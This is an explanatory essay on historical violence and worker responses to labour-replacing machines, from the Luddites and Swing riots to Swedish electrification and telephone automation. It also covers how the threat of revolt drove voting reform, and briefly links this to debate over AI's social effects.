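The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has been falling for centuries. His case relies heavily on deaths as a share of the population. By that measure even the Second World War looks less exceptional, since its battle deaths were under 1% of the world's population, while 3.2% of the early European farmers had fatal head wounds. The comparison is rough, because it compares one war with whole lifetimes and leaves out civilians who were murdered or starved during the war. Fibiger and colleagues complain that Pinker almost entirely ignored the skeletons of early farmers. If farming made people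 more violent, we can learn little about the hunter-gatherers before it from a decline measured from that high point.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects to any division of war deaths by world population, because it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The world's population has grown so much in two centuries that dividing by it will make almost any series of wars seem to decline. I think both measures are legitimate. The share of people killed is the right measure of the risk to an ordinary person, and the raw numbers are better for judging whether states have changed their behavior.

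Clauset tested the raw numbers using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that new wars began at random, about one every 1.9 years, and that their sizes followed a power law. In a power law, the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), and he estimated α at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 deaths. At that value, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset calculates that if people's heights followed a power law with today's average, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured only a few hundred people could easily miss the very tall ones and wrongly conclude that they no longer existed.

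The drop in large wars after the Second World War could be due to chance. Clauset called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He simulated many histories by keeping the dates of all 95 wars in the data and giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical record. In 62% of these simulations, there was a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. The years after 1940 also look much less unusual compared with the nineteenth century than with the period of the two world wars, because only nine large wars began in the 91 years before 1914, about one a decade.

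Clauset's test can rule out a dramatic change in how often states fight large wars, but it would miss a moderate one. He estimated that the pattern after 1940 would have to continue for another century before it could be clearly distinguished from luck. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also rejected the idea that war is in decline. Other researchers looked for the date that best divides the record into two different periods. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) recounts that several found a break around 1950 or 1965, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates.

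None of these results can show whether industry made war worse. Clauset's series begins in 1823, when British mills had already been running for decades, so it has no pre-industrial period for comparison. It also leaves out civil wars such as the Taiping Rebellion and counts only deaths in battle.

### Is history reassuring?

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that farming and industry both harmed the vast majority of the people they first affected, whatever they did for later generations. Farmers ate worse and suffered more disease than foragers. Industrial towns were filthy and dangerous, and death rates there rose in the middle of the nineteenth century, before sewers and clean water brought them down. The post argues that this harm occurred because technologies that change production or coordination tend to help the powerful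 first. It makes an exception for technologies such as vaccines, which help people directly.

As an argument about welfare, this is mostly right, though the post overstates it. It claims that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which is far too high, since many industrial workers were still in small workshops or at home. Farming also spread so slowly that few people lived through the whole change. Most early farmers were born to farmers, and many would never have been born if their ancestors had kept foraging. Whether a larger and sicker population is worse than a smaller and healthier one is a moral question that we can't answer from skeletons.

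This argument is much weaker when applied to violence. People in the Middle East had been farming for thousands of years before injuries peaked and then declined. Deaths in Britain's industrial towns came mainly from disease, and the country was largely at peace at home. The worst industrial wars came after 1914, when people in the industrial countries were living longer than their grandparents had. The periods of greatest hardship and greatest bloodshed were often different, so evidence of one is not good evidence of the other.

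The post's author gives odds of two to one that, even if AI turns out well, people will widely agree that it made things worse for a time. That could happen without a war. But a commenter on the post adds that industrial warfare would look far worse if there had been a third world war. In Clauset's model, which assumes a constant risk of war, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% in any given century.

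## When did machines that replaced workers provoke violence?

Britain industrialised without a civil war, but between 1811 and 1832 knitters, weavers and farm labourers smashed well over a thousand machines. The government sent soldiers, hanged some of the culprits and shipped hundreds more to Australia. Yet most new machines of the period met little resistance, including many that did work people used to do for pay, which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls replacing technologies. It is therefore useful to compare the machines that workers attacked with the ones they left alone.

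### The Luddites

The first great wave of machine-breaking began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, skilled workers who made stockings on hand-powered frames. Many rented their frames from merchants called hosiers. In February 1811, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, knitters broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and removed the jack-wires, without which the frames couldn't run. They left the wires in local churches, planning to keep them there until the hosiers paid fair prices. When this failed, a crowd smashed about 60 frames on the night of 11 March. The knitters claimed to follow a General Ludd, a fictional leader named after Ned Lud, who was said to have destroyed frames in Leicester in 1779.

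The stocking frame was about two hundred years old. The knitters objected to wide frames, which made cheap material that was cut and sewn into shoddy stockings. They also objected to "colts", workers who hadn't served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. When knitters attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell that November, they destroyed the wide frames and left the standard ones.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot" in *The machine breakers* (1952). He explained that knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund, so a strike could easily collapse. Breaking the frames stopped others from working them during a dispute. On this reading, which most later historians share, the Midlands Luddites were mainly fighting over pay and broke machines as leverage.

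The Yorkshire Luddites faced a machine that really did replace them. Croppers trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds, and the new shearing frame made the job require much less skill. The Luddites first wrecked frames in small workshops, then attacked the mills. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* describes the biggest attack, in April 1812, when between 130 and 150 men tried to storm William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Five soldiers and four workers fired about 140 rounds from inside, and two attackers died. Just over two weeks later, Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

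In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms, often during riots over the price of food. Coal miners joined in, although the looms did not threaten their jobs.

The Luddite movement was largely over by early 1813. In *Writings of the Luddites*, Binfield (2004) says it ended because the government lifted wartime trade restrictions that had cut off export markets, food became cheaper, some employers made concessions, and spies and soldiers helped suppress it. He concludes that machines were not the main cause of the unrest, because the anger subsided even though the machines remained. Frame-breaking broke out again in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816. In 1816 farm labourers in East Anglia also broke threshing machines, and a crowd at Brandon in Suffolk carried a banner that read "Bread or Blood".

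### Petitions, troops and hangings

Many of these workers had tried legal means first. Weavers petitioned for help, once with a supposed 130,000 signatures, and got almost nothing. Parliament had banned unions in 1799, during what Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* describes as a panic over high food prices and the French Revolution. In 1809 it repealed the old law against hiring untrained workers in the woollen trades.

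Even after the frame-breaking had begun, the knitters' committee lobbied for more than five months for a bill to regulate the trade. The House of Lords rejected it in a single afternoon in July 1812, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012). Lord Liverpool, prime minister since June, believed that the legislature "ought not to interfere" in such cases, as quoted by Victorian Web.

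Parliament intervened to protect the machines. In 1812 it raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Hobsbawm points out that this was far more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged three men for Horsfall's murder, and eight days later they hanged fourteen others. Courts elsewhere were less severe. A special court in Lancashire passed eight death sentences, some of them for food riots, and judges in Nottingham transported seven men.

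By closing the legal routes, Parliament left the workers with few peaceful ways to win anything, but this doesn't fully explain the violence. Country knitters used unions and the courts less than Nottingham knitters did, yet they broke more frames.

### Machines that workers accepted

Hobsbawm gives examples of machines that caused little trouble. Printers accepted power presses after 1815. Coal miners, who rioted readily over other things, tolerated new devices that did not replace the men at the coalface. In 1778–80 crowds in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones that suited only factories.

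Reactions to the same machine could also vary by region. Scribbling engines, which prepared wool for spinning, met some early opposition in Yorkshire, but workers there came to accept them because scribbling was only one of their tasks. Griffin reports that workers in the west of England, who specialized in scribbling and did nothing else, fought the engines for much longer.

It also mattered whether people had other work to go to. Many hand spinners displaced by machines moved into weaving, because cheap yarn had created a boom in cloth. When the power loom arrived a generation later, weavers had no similar trade to move into. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that handloom weavers in the cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 in 1820, before adjusting for prices. The article attributes the fall to the power loom, but wartime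 disruption and a glut of weavers must explain part of it, since hand looms still greatly outnumbered power looms in 1820.

### Engels' pause

Weavers did unusually badly, but the average British worker didn't gain much either. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for the cost of living rose by only 12%. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) quotes these figures from the economic historian Robert Allen. Allen called the period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's industrial workers in the 1840s.

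*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) estimated that the rate of profit doubled and that profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of workers and landowners. The pause ended around the middle of the nineteenth century. Allen saw a benefit in it, because factory owners saved much of their profit and their investment drove later growth. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021), a survey, found that wage inequality increased between 1770 and 1840 while the average real wage stayed flat.

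In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Nicholas Crafts accepts that workers' living standards grew more slowly than output but disputes the reason. He distinguishes between what a wage can buy and how much an employer must sell to pay it. Suppose a mill worker's pay and the price of cloth both fall by a fifth, while the price of bread stays the same. She can afford less bread, but her employer must sell as much cloth as before to pay her. Crafts found that wages measured by what employers had to sell rose about as fast as productivity, so labour's share of national income changed little. In the working paper, he concluded that economists who want an example of machines badly reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

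The dispute matters more for deciding whether factory owners grew rich at their workers' expense than for explaining riots. Wages stagnated for decades, whereas machine-breaking came in short bursts, in 1811–12, 1816, 1822, 1826 and 1830. Griffin notes that the major outbreaks coincided with financial crises or depressions. Long stagnation may have left families with nothing to fall back on when a slump came, but testing this requires local data rather than national averages, and the best local data come from the countryside.

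### The Captain Swing riots

Before machines, farm labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it loose from its husks with a flail. The work was exhausting, but it provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and its use spread faster after 1810 as the machines became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold. Women and boys could help run it, so it created no new skilled jobs for the men it displaced.

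On 24 August 1830, about two dozen men destroyed a threshing machine near Elham in Kent. Over the next three months, similar groups rose across the south and east of England, and farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing". Rioters also set fires and demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties in 1830–32. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

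Caprettini and Voth wanted to know whether threshing machines had caused the riots, but no one had kept a list of where the machines were. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers and found 549 advertisements, some offering farms with threshing machines for sale or rent and others from manufacturers naming their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys. Their data cover 9,674 parishes and about 600 machines.

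In parishes with no recorded machine, the chance of a riot was 13.6%. In parishes with one or more, it was 26.1%. Caprettini and Voth also report winter unemployment of 5.5% in places without machines and 7.6% in places with them, and no difference in summer, when nobody threshed. (Their summary statistics put average winter unemployment at 12.8%, so the two lower figures probably measure how far it exceeded the summer rate.)

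Parishes had about 0.4 more riots for each recorded machine, after adjusting for other differences between parishes, such as population density, the share of people working in farming and the distance from Elham.

### Using soil to find the cause

This comparison has a weakness, because farmers chose where to use the machines. A farmer who feared his labourers might decide not to buy one, and then the angriest parishes would have the fewest machines. To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrumental variable, much like the fast streams in the earlier example of cotton mills. Their argument has five steps:

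1. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat. Farmers could thresh oats and barley more cheaply by hand.
2. British farmers preferred to sow wheat on light soil, because the country's heavy clay held water and was hard to work.
3. Parishes with more clay therefore had fewer machines. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a similar parish with none. This is a large gap, since the average parish had only 0.062.
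4. The parish with only heavy soil also had 0.218 fewer riots.
5. If soil affected riots only through the machines, the missing 0.034 machines explain the missing 0.218 riots. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 6.4 riots per machine.

Soil might have affected riots in other ways, for example if wheat farms left more men idle in winter whether or not they had machines. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy-soil parishes resembled the others in population density, occupations, spending on the poor and the share of land under cereals. These parishes had also seen about as much unrest as the others before 1830. That is only weak reassurance, because they found just 679 incidents in the newspapers for the seventy or so years before Swing, too few to reveal a modest difference.

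The estimate of 6.4 is about sixteen times the 0.4 from the plain comparison. Part of the gap arises because farmers' caution hides some of the machines' effect in the plain comparison. Missing records, which don't affect the soil maps, probably matter more. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements that mentioned one. Many parishes that seem to have had no machine therefore did have one, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were.

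But the missing records also make 6.4 misleading as the effect of a single machine. If the sources recorded only about one machine in nine, each machine actually caused about 0.7 riots. Even with this correction, the estimate implies too many riots in total. At 6.4 for each of the 600 recorded machines, there would have been over 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The margin of error runs from about 3.2 to 9.5, and the low end would attribute nearly two thirds of the riots to machines, which is more plausible. The study is therefore good evidence that threshing machines caused riots, but it doesn't reliably show how many they caused.

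### Where the machines did less damage

Threshing machines provoked much less unrest near manufacturing centres. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 such centres and found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the closer half. This was probably because labourers who lost their winter threshing could look for work in a nearby town.

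Enclosure had the opposite effect. Landowners had been fencing off common land where many labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. The link between machines and riots was noticeably stronger where more land was enclosed, presumably because labourers there had only their wages to live on.

Both results come from the plain comparison, because the soil method becomes unreliable with half the data. Caprettini and Voth call them only suggestive, and parishes near factory towns probably differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits what happened to the spinners, who could take up weaving, and to the weavers, who had no other work to take up.

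### Why 1830?

Some farmers in West Sussex had been using threshing machines for almost forty years before anyone broke them, so the machines can't explain why the attacks began in 1830. The spring and summer of that year were unusually wet, and the harvest was poor. News of revolutions in France and Belgium also arrived. Radicals in Maidstone displayed the French tricolour, and one machine-breaker at Elham reportedly promised to deal with the parsons the next year and the statesmen the year after. Most of the rioters' demands were more modest, though.

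The harvest and the news from abroad affected the whole country at about the same time, so they can help explain why the riots began in 1830 but are much less useful for explaining why one village rioted and the next didn't. The machines help explain that difference between villages, so these explanations are more compatible than they seem.

The Poor Law, under which each parish supported its own poor, is a more serious rival explanation because relief varied from place to place. In much of east Sussex and Surrey, labourers rioted over wages and relief but broke few threshing machines, so machines were clearly not necessary for a riot. Caprettini and Voth didn't have enough data to adjust for discontent with the Poor Law or for Irish workers who competed for jobs.

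Riots also spread from one place to another. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that news of them travelled through personal and trading contacts, not through the transport network or newspapers. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that this contagion multiplied the effect of social and economic causes by 2.65, so grievances that would have produced 100 riots on their own would produce 265. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, found that riots spread more easily to places with economic troubles and people who could lead a crowd.

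Griffin thinks a lenient court helped the riots spread. The first Elham machine-breakers got four days in jail, when the maximum was seven years' transportation, and labourers elsewhere took this as approval. But Leon-Ablan and colleagues found that although news did spread the riots, it was not news about repression. The light sentence may have encouraged people in Kent, who knew the men and the magistrates, but had little effect further away.

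### Did repression work, and did machine-breaking?

The government became harsher as the riots moved west. It sent troops, and magistrates enrolled large numbers of special constables. The courts heard 1,976 cases and passed 252 death sentences. According to the encyclopedia entry *Captain Swing*, 19 people were executed, all but three for arson, and 505 were sentenced to transportation. Caprettini and Voth attribute all 252 death sentences to a special commission, but Griffin counts 227 from the special commissions, with five hangings, so the higher figure must include sentences from the ordinary courts.

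Troops and mass arrests helped to end the open riots in Hampshire, Berkshire and Wiltshire within days, but the violence continued. Griffin (2009), in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, searched newspapers and official letters from the south-east and found almost eleven times as many fires in the year after the trials began as earlier historians had counted. Arson in 1831 was far above the level of any year before Swing, and it took until the autumn of 1833 for the campaign to break up. Repression seems to have moved people from marching in daylight to setting fires at night. The riots also helped push Parliament into the electoral reform of 1832.

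Machine-breaking was more likely to slow the spread of machines when employers wanted them less. The Luddites didn't stop the cotton and woollen mills, whose owners could afford guards and had a great deal to gain from the machines. Attacks in Wiltshire in 1802 delayed new cloth-finishing machines for several years. Farm labourers, who were poorer and less organised than either group, had the most success in keeping machines out. Their wage increases soon disappeared, but in many districts threshing machines didn't come back into general use until the 1840s.

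Many farmers may have been glad of an excuse to stop using threshing machines. The machines were expensive and not always profitable, and large farmers used them to undercut small ones. In one part of Wiltshire, farmers left their machines in the open for the crowds to destroy. So many magistrates advised farmers to stop using them that the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, wrote to insist that the law protected machines like any other property. Hobsbawm thought it impossible to tell how much of the delay was due to the labourers and how much to employers who had never much wanted the machines.

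## Why did later automation bring strikes and reforms more often than riots?

English workers mostly stopped breaking machines after the 1830s, although employers kept buying them. Around 1900, as electric motors, assembly lines and then automatic telephone exchanges spread through the industrial countries, workers were far more likely to strike, join unions or vote than to break machines.

One explanation is that the later technologies created better jobs. Another is that governments made concessions, above all the right to vote, which gave people a better way to pursue their grievances than rioting. Both may be true, but they imply different reactions to machines that destroy work and create none. Violence should return if better jobs kept the peace, but people who lose their work should still turn to parliaments and elections if concessions did.

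### Replacing and enabling

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey distinguishes replacing technologies, such as the shearing frame that did the croppers' work, from enabling technologies. Enabling technologies make workers more productive or give them new tasks, so employers want more workers. A power drill, for example, lets a miner cut more rock in a day.

Whether a machine replaces workers or makes them more productive affects how much they can threaten an owner by stopping work. Once a frame could do a cropper's job, the mill owner lost little if the cropper stopped. A miner with a power drill produced more than one with a pick, so stopping work cost the mine owner more.

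Many machines replace one group of workers and help another. Spinning machines, for example, replaced hand spinners but helped weavers. So to predict trouble, we need to know whose work a machine takes and whether those people can find other work. Frey thinks electricity and other new technologies of the late nineteenth century met less resistance than the early textile machines because they created many good jobs that were fairly easy to learn.

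### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

Sweden is a good place to test this. It had almost no coal, so it turned to electricity early, and it was one of the most strike-prone countries in the industrial world. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, studied how electricity affected strikes in 2,470 parishes. (A summary of the research on VoxEU gives the number as 2,487.)

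A simple comparison of parishes with and without electricity could mislead, because power companies might build lines to places where industry was already booming, and booming industries tend to have more strikes. Molinder and colleagues needed places that got electricity because of where they happened to lie. The Swedish state had built a large hydroelectric plant at Olidan in the west, which began supplying power in 1908, and by 1916 it had built another at Älvkarleby in the east. It chose the sites mainly for their waterfalls and planned from early on to connect them, so parishes between the two plants had easier access to power.

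The study compares 192 parishes along this connection, called the Western Line, with the rest of the country. In 1900 the two groups had workforces of similar size and no statistically clear difference in strikes. The study uses difference-in-differences, like the study of potatoes and battles, and adjusts for railways, other power lines and events that affected a whole county.

After a parish joined the Western Line, the number of strikes rose by about 11% and the number of strikers by about 42%. The chance of a parish having any strike rose by about 8 percentage points. Strikes hadn't been increasing faster in these parishes than in others before the power arrived.

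Most of the increase came from what Molinder and colleagues call offensive strikes, in which workers demanded higher pay. These rose by almost 10%, while defensive strikes, against pay cuts or layoffs, rose by about 3%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between the two is only suggestive. But open resistance to machines was certainly rare. Sweden had more than 5,600 strikes between 1891 and 1920, and Molinder and colleagues could identify only two that might have been attempts to block new technology.

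Electricity also created work. The labour force in the connected parishes grew by about 11%, and the share of people in farming fell by 2.3 percentage points as medium-skilled jobs became more common. Strikes increased in industry and services, where employers wanted more workers, but not noticeably in farming. They increased only in parishes that were already fairly industrial, where employers probably found it harder to hire replacements. Owners who had invested in electric machinery may also have lost more money each day it stood idle.

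Electric motors could thresh grain, work that English farm labourers had fought to keep in 1830. A three-horsepower motor cost less than an unskilled worker's yearly wage and saved a great deal of labour on a farm that had threshed by hand. Yet Swedish farm labourers did not respond with a wave of strikes. Perhaps they could find factory jobs, as labourers near English manufacturing towns probably could. But they also had no lasting national union until 1918, and workers have little to gain by striking when their jobs are disappearing. We therefore can't tell from the number of strikes whether they were content or too weak to strike.

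Swedish strike statistics also left out violence, so the study can't show whether electricity led to fights or sabotage. Some labour disputes of the period did turn violent. In 1908 a bomber targeted British strikebreakers, rather than machines, on a ship in Malmö, and employers stopped importing such workers.

The table shows what strikers wanted, using figures from the working paper, *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2019).

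| Period | Strikes | For higher pay | Against pay cuts or layoffs | Union recognition and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–05 | 803 | 37% | 15% | 48% |
| 1906–10 | 1,118 | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| 1911–15 | 528 | 51% | 15% | 35% |
| 1916–20 | 2,336 | 66% | 7% | 26% |

Demands for higher pay became much more common after 1915, but Swedish prices more than doubled during the First World War, so many of these workers were only trying to keep up. Comparing parishes removes the effect of national inflation on the number of strikes, but the label "offensive" still makes some of these strikes sound more ambitious than they were.

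### The telephone operators

The automatic telephone exchange was more clearly a replacing technology. In the early twentieth century, operators connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. The operators did not revolt when, between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network and callers began to dial numbers themselves.

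James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the change in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) by comparing cities that switched over in different years. Most operators' jobs in a city disappeared, but young women who entered the labour market afterwards were no less likely to find work. More of them took office jobs or service jobs, such as waiting tables. But ten years later, the women who had already been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

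A replacing technology doesn't always provoke violence, even when it eliminates most of an occupation. Comparing the telephone operators with the weavers suggests why. Weavers often lived in communities that depended on the trade, and parents had taught it to their children. Many operators stayed for only a few years before they married, and AT&T automated one city at a time, so only a small share of the country's operators lost their jobs in any one year. Younger women could become typists instead. The change still harmed the women who worked at the switchboards.

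### Why would the rich share power?

Better jobs can't fully explain why protest became more peaceful, because some people always lose. Governments can also give those people reasons to protest peacefully. The most important concession of the nineteenth century was the right to vote. It is puzzling that the rich granted it, because it allowed poorer people to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that the rich did so to prevent a revolution.

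Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a rich elite that governs and a poor majority that can't vote but can revolt. In the simple version that Acemoglu (2019) taught in *Political Economy Lecture 8*, a revolt always succeeds but permanently destroys part of the economy. The poor then share everything that is left, and the rich get nothing.

Let θ be the share of income that the rich hold and μ the share that a revolt would destroy. If total income is 100, the poor have 100 × (1 − θ) without a revolt and 100 × (1 − μ) after one. The poor gain from a revolt when θ is greater than μ. Suppose the rich hold 60% and a revolt would destroy 50%. The poor have 40 now and would have 50 after a revolt, a gain of 10 every year. If the rich held only 45%, the poor would already have 55 and would lose by revolting.

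A machine that moves income from workers to owners can therefore make revolt worthwhile, for example by raising the rich's share of income from 45% to 60%. Technology can also make revolt less worthwhile, if a modern economy is easier to wreck and a revolt would leave less to share.

The rich could prevent the revolt by giving the poor 10 a year, if the poor believed the payments would continue. But Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, point out that the threat of revolution is often temporary. It may depend on a crisis that weakens the government or brings enough people into the streets. Once the crisis ends, the rich can stop paying, and the poor can't force them to start again. This is a commitment problem, like that of the mill owners and their pensions.

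Suppose the poor can revolt in only one year out of ten. Even if the rich handed over all their income in that year, the poor would have 100 once and 40 in each of the other nine years, an average of 46. If they care about future years about as much as the present one, they would do better to revolt while they can and have 50 every year. No payment the rich would make is large enough to prevent this, and the poor wouldn't believe a promise of more.

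The vote solves this problem by changing who sets taxes in the quiet years. A poor majority that controls parliament doesn't need a crisis to get its 10. The rich pay more tax than they would like, but they keep the rest, which is better than losing everything. But the rich can sometimes take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson note that many military coups in Latin America were attempts to reduce redistribution.

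The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the poor act as one person. A real labourer who joined a revolt risked hanging, and if it succeeded without him, he would share the benefits anyway. Riots can therefore frighten a government even when they do little damage, because they show that people have managed to act together.

### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is a useful test because Parliament debated it during and just after the Captain Swing riots. At the time, no more than 3% of English people could vote. Most of the port of Dunwich had fallen into the sea, but its 232 inhabitants still had two members of Parliament (MPs), while Manchester had none. The Whig party wanted to move seats to the growing cities and give the vote to more men of property. The Tories opposed this. Earl Grey, who became the Whig prime minister in November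 1830, told the House of Lords that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

The bill passed its first important vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey needed a bigger majority, so he had the king call an election for the spring of 1831. The election became in effect a referendum on reform, and the Whigs won easily.

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) asked whether the Swing riots had helped the Whigs and their Radical allies win seats. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared these counts with the share of seats the Whigs and Radicals won, adjusting for earlier election results, the local economy and the power of local patrons, the landowners who controlled many seats.

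Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. That share rose from 42.9% in the 1830 election to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this increase to the riots, but their own figures suggest about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points each account for about 4.5 of the 13.7 points.

Riots might also have been more common in places where opinion was changing for some other reason. Aidt and Franck therefore used walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent to each constituency as an instrumental variable. They date the first disturbances in Sevenoaks to 3 August 1830, three weeks before the machine-breaking near Elham. The riots spread along the roads, so places further away had fewer of them. This method gives a much larger effect, about 2.5 points per riot.

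That estimate is hard to take literally. Multiplied by 9.5 riots, it comes to 24 points, which implies that the reformers would have lost a lot of ground without the riots. Sevenoaks is also close to London, so the walking time may reflect the capital's influence. Aidt and Franck adjust for each place's links to London and type of farming. But when they also adjust for latitude and longitude, the walking time predicts riots too weakly to measure their effect well, although a test designed for weak predictors still detects an effect.

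Their other checks are more persuasive. Places that later had riots were not already moving towards the reformers in 1826 or 1830. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831, so voters seem to have reacted to riots near their homes rather than to news from elsewhere.

They may also have been reacting to the punishments, since a government that crushed the riots could look safe. Aidt and Franck found mixed evidence for this. Reformers did better in counties where courts passed more harsh sentences but worse in those where the government set up special courts. Adjusting for both made little difference to the estimated effect of the riots.

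The riots didn't win the labourers the vote. The 1832 Act only increased the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, and the new voters were mostly middle class. Aidt and Franck think existing voters feared that radical leaders would join forces with the labourers, and hoped that a limited reform would satisfy enough of the discontented middle class to prevent it. This fits the idea that fear of revolution leads to reform, except that the rich gave the vote to people who might have led a revolt rather than, as in the model, to the people who might revolt.

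### Riots or petitions?

The same researchers, Aidt and Franck, reached a different result when they studied Parliament itself in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*. They compared how 466 English MPs voted on 22 March 1831, when the bill survived by 302 to 301, with the petitions from their constituencies and the protests in their counties. The protest data came from the historian Charles Tilly, whose team had spent twelve years collecting reports from London periodicals.

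Rural violence had no clear effect on how MPs voted. Urban violence did when Aidt and Franck tested it alone. An additional 10,000 participants in a county raised the chance that its MPs supported reform by 24 percentage points. The same increase in participants at peaceful meetings and demonstrations about reform raised it by 2.5 points, although those events drew much larger crowds. When Aidt and Franck tested everything together, only petitions and the peaceful meetings and demonstrations still had a clear effect.

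The vote was so close that small effects mattered. If every constituency had gone from sending few petitions (the 25th percentile) to many (the 75th), about ten more English MPs would have voted for the bill. Self-interest also mattered, as MPs for counties, which were due to gain many seats, were 27 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

The two studies can both be right, because they concern different people. Many MPs spent the winter in London and never saw a burning hayrick, while voters and patrons lived near the fires. The election study also counts riots within 10 kilometres, whereas the study of MPs counts participants across a whole county. Swing crowds were usually small, so the study of MPs is a weaker test of whether rural violence mattered.

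Peaceful persuasion is also hard to separate from the fear of revolt. In May 1830 more than 100,000 people attended a peaceful meeting in Warwickshire, but a nervous landowner might well have wondered what a crowd that size could do if Parliament ignored it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich respond to the power of the poor to revolt, whether or not there has been any violence. The study of MPs is good evidence that reformers could win votes without violence, but it doesn't rule out that MPs feared a revolt.

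Aidt and Franck acknowledge that the election was only one of five hurdles the bill had to overcome, and that the Whig leaders had wanted reform long before the riots. They think Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually without the riots, but not in 1832.

There is broader evidence that fear can bring reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that a revolution somewhere in Europe between 1820 and 1938 was associated with a 75% increase in the odds that neighbouring countries would extend the vote. A 9% chance, for example, would rise to about 15%. In March 1848, after hearing about the fighting in Vienna and Berlin, the king of Denmark offered a liberal constitution to the crowd outside his palace. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, riots that followed droughts also made democratic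 change more likely.

The economist Roger Congleton disagrees. He points out that countries passed these reforms under their existing constitutional rules, that no country had a large revolt before every reform, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. These are good reasons to doubt that revolt is necessary for reform or always produces it. They are weaker evidence that fear played no part, because legislators who fear revolt can still pass laws in the usual way.

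### Unions, factory laws and insurance

The vote can't explain why English workers stopped breaking machines. Machine-breaking had become rare long before many working men in the towns got the vote in 1867 and most farm labourers got it in 1884. The Parliament elected after the 1832 Reform Act also did little for the poor. It limited children's working hours in textile factories in 1833, but made poor relief much harsher in 1834. Aidt and Franck describe both laws as favouring the existing elite.

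The dates don't fit Sweden well either. Organised strikes replaced riots there in the second half of the nineteenth century, when many working men still couldn't vote in parliamentary elections.

The growth of unions fits the dates better. Hobsbawm thought the Nottinghamshire knitters broke machines to keep work stopped during disputes. A union can do this by supporting its members while they are on strike and persuading others not to work. Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824, though the law still restricted what they could do. In Sweden, about half of all metalworkers belonged to a union by 1900, and in 1905 their union won a national agreement with employers.

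The strikes that replaced riots could still be bitter. In 1909 Swedish employers locked out their workers, the unions responded with a general strike, and more than 300,000 people stopped work. The workers lost and many unions were weak for years afterwards, but the defeat didn't lead to an armed revolt.

Governments also began to insure workers against some of the risks of industrial life. Germany introduced insurance against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884 and old age in 1889. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped to win workers away from the socialists, whose organisations he had banned. The earlier arithmetic helps explain why a ruler might choose insurance over sharing power. If the poor can revolt every second year, payments of 20 in those years are enough to raise their average income from 40 to 50. Frequent threats of revolt can keep the rich making these payments, so they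 have less need to give up control.

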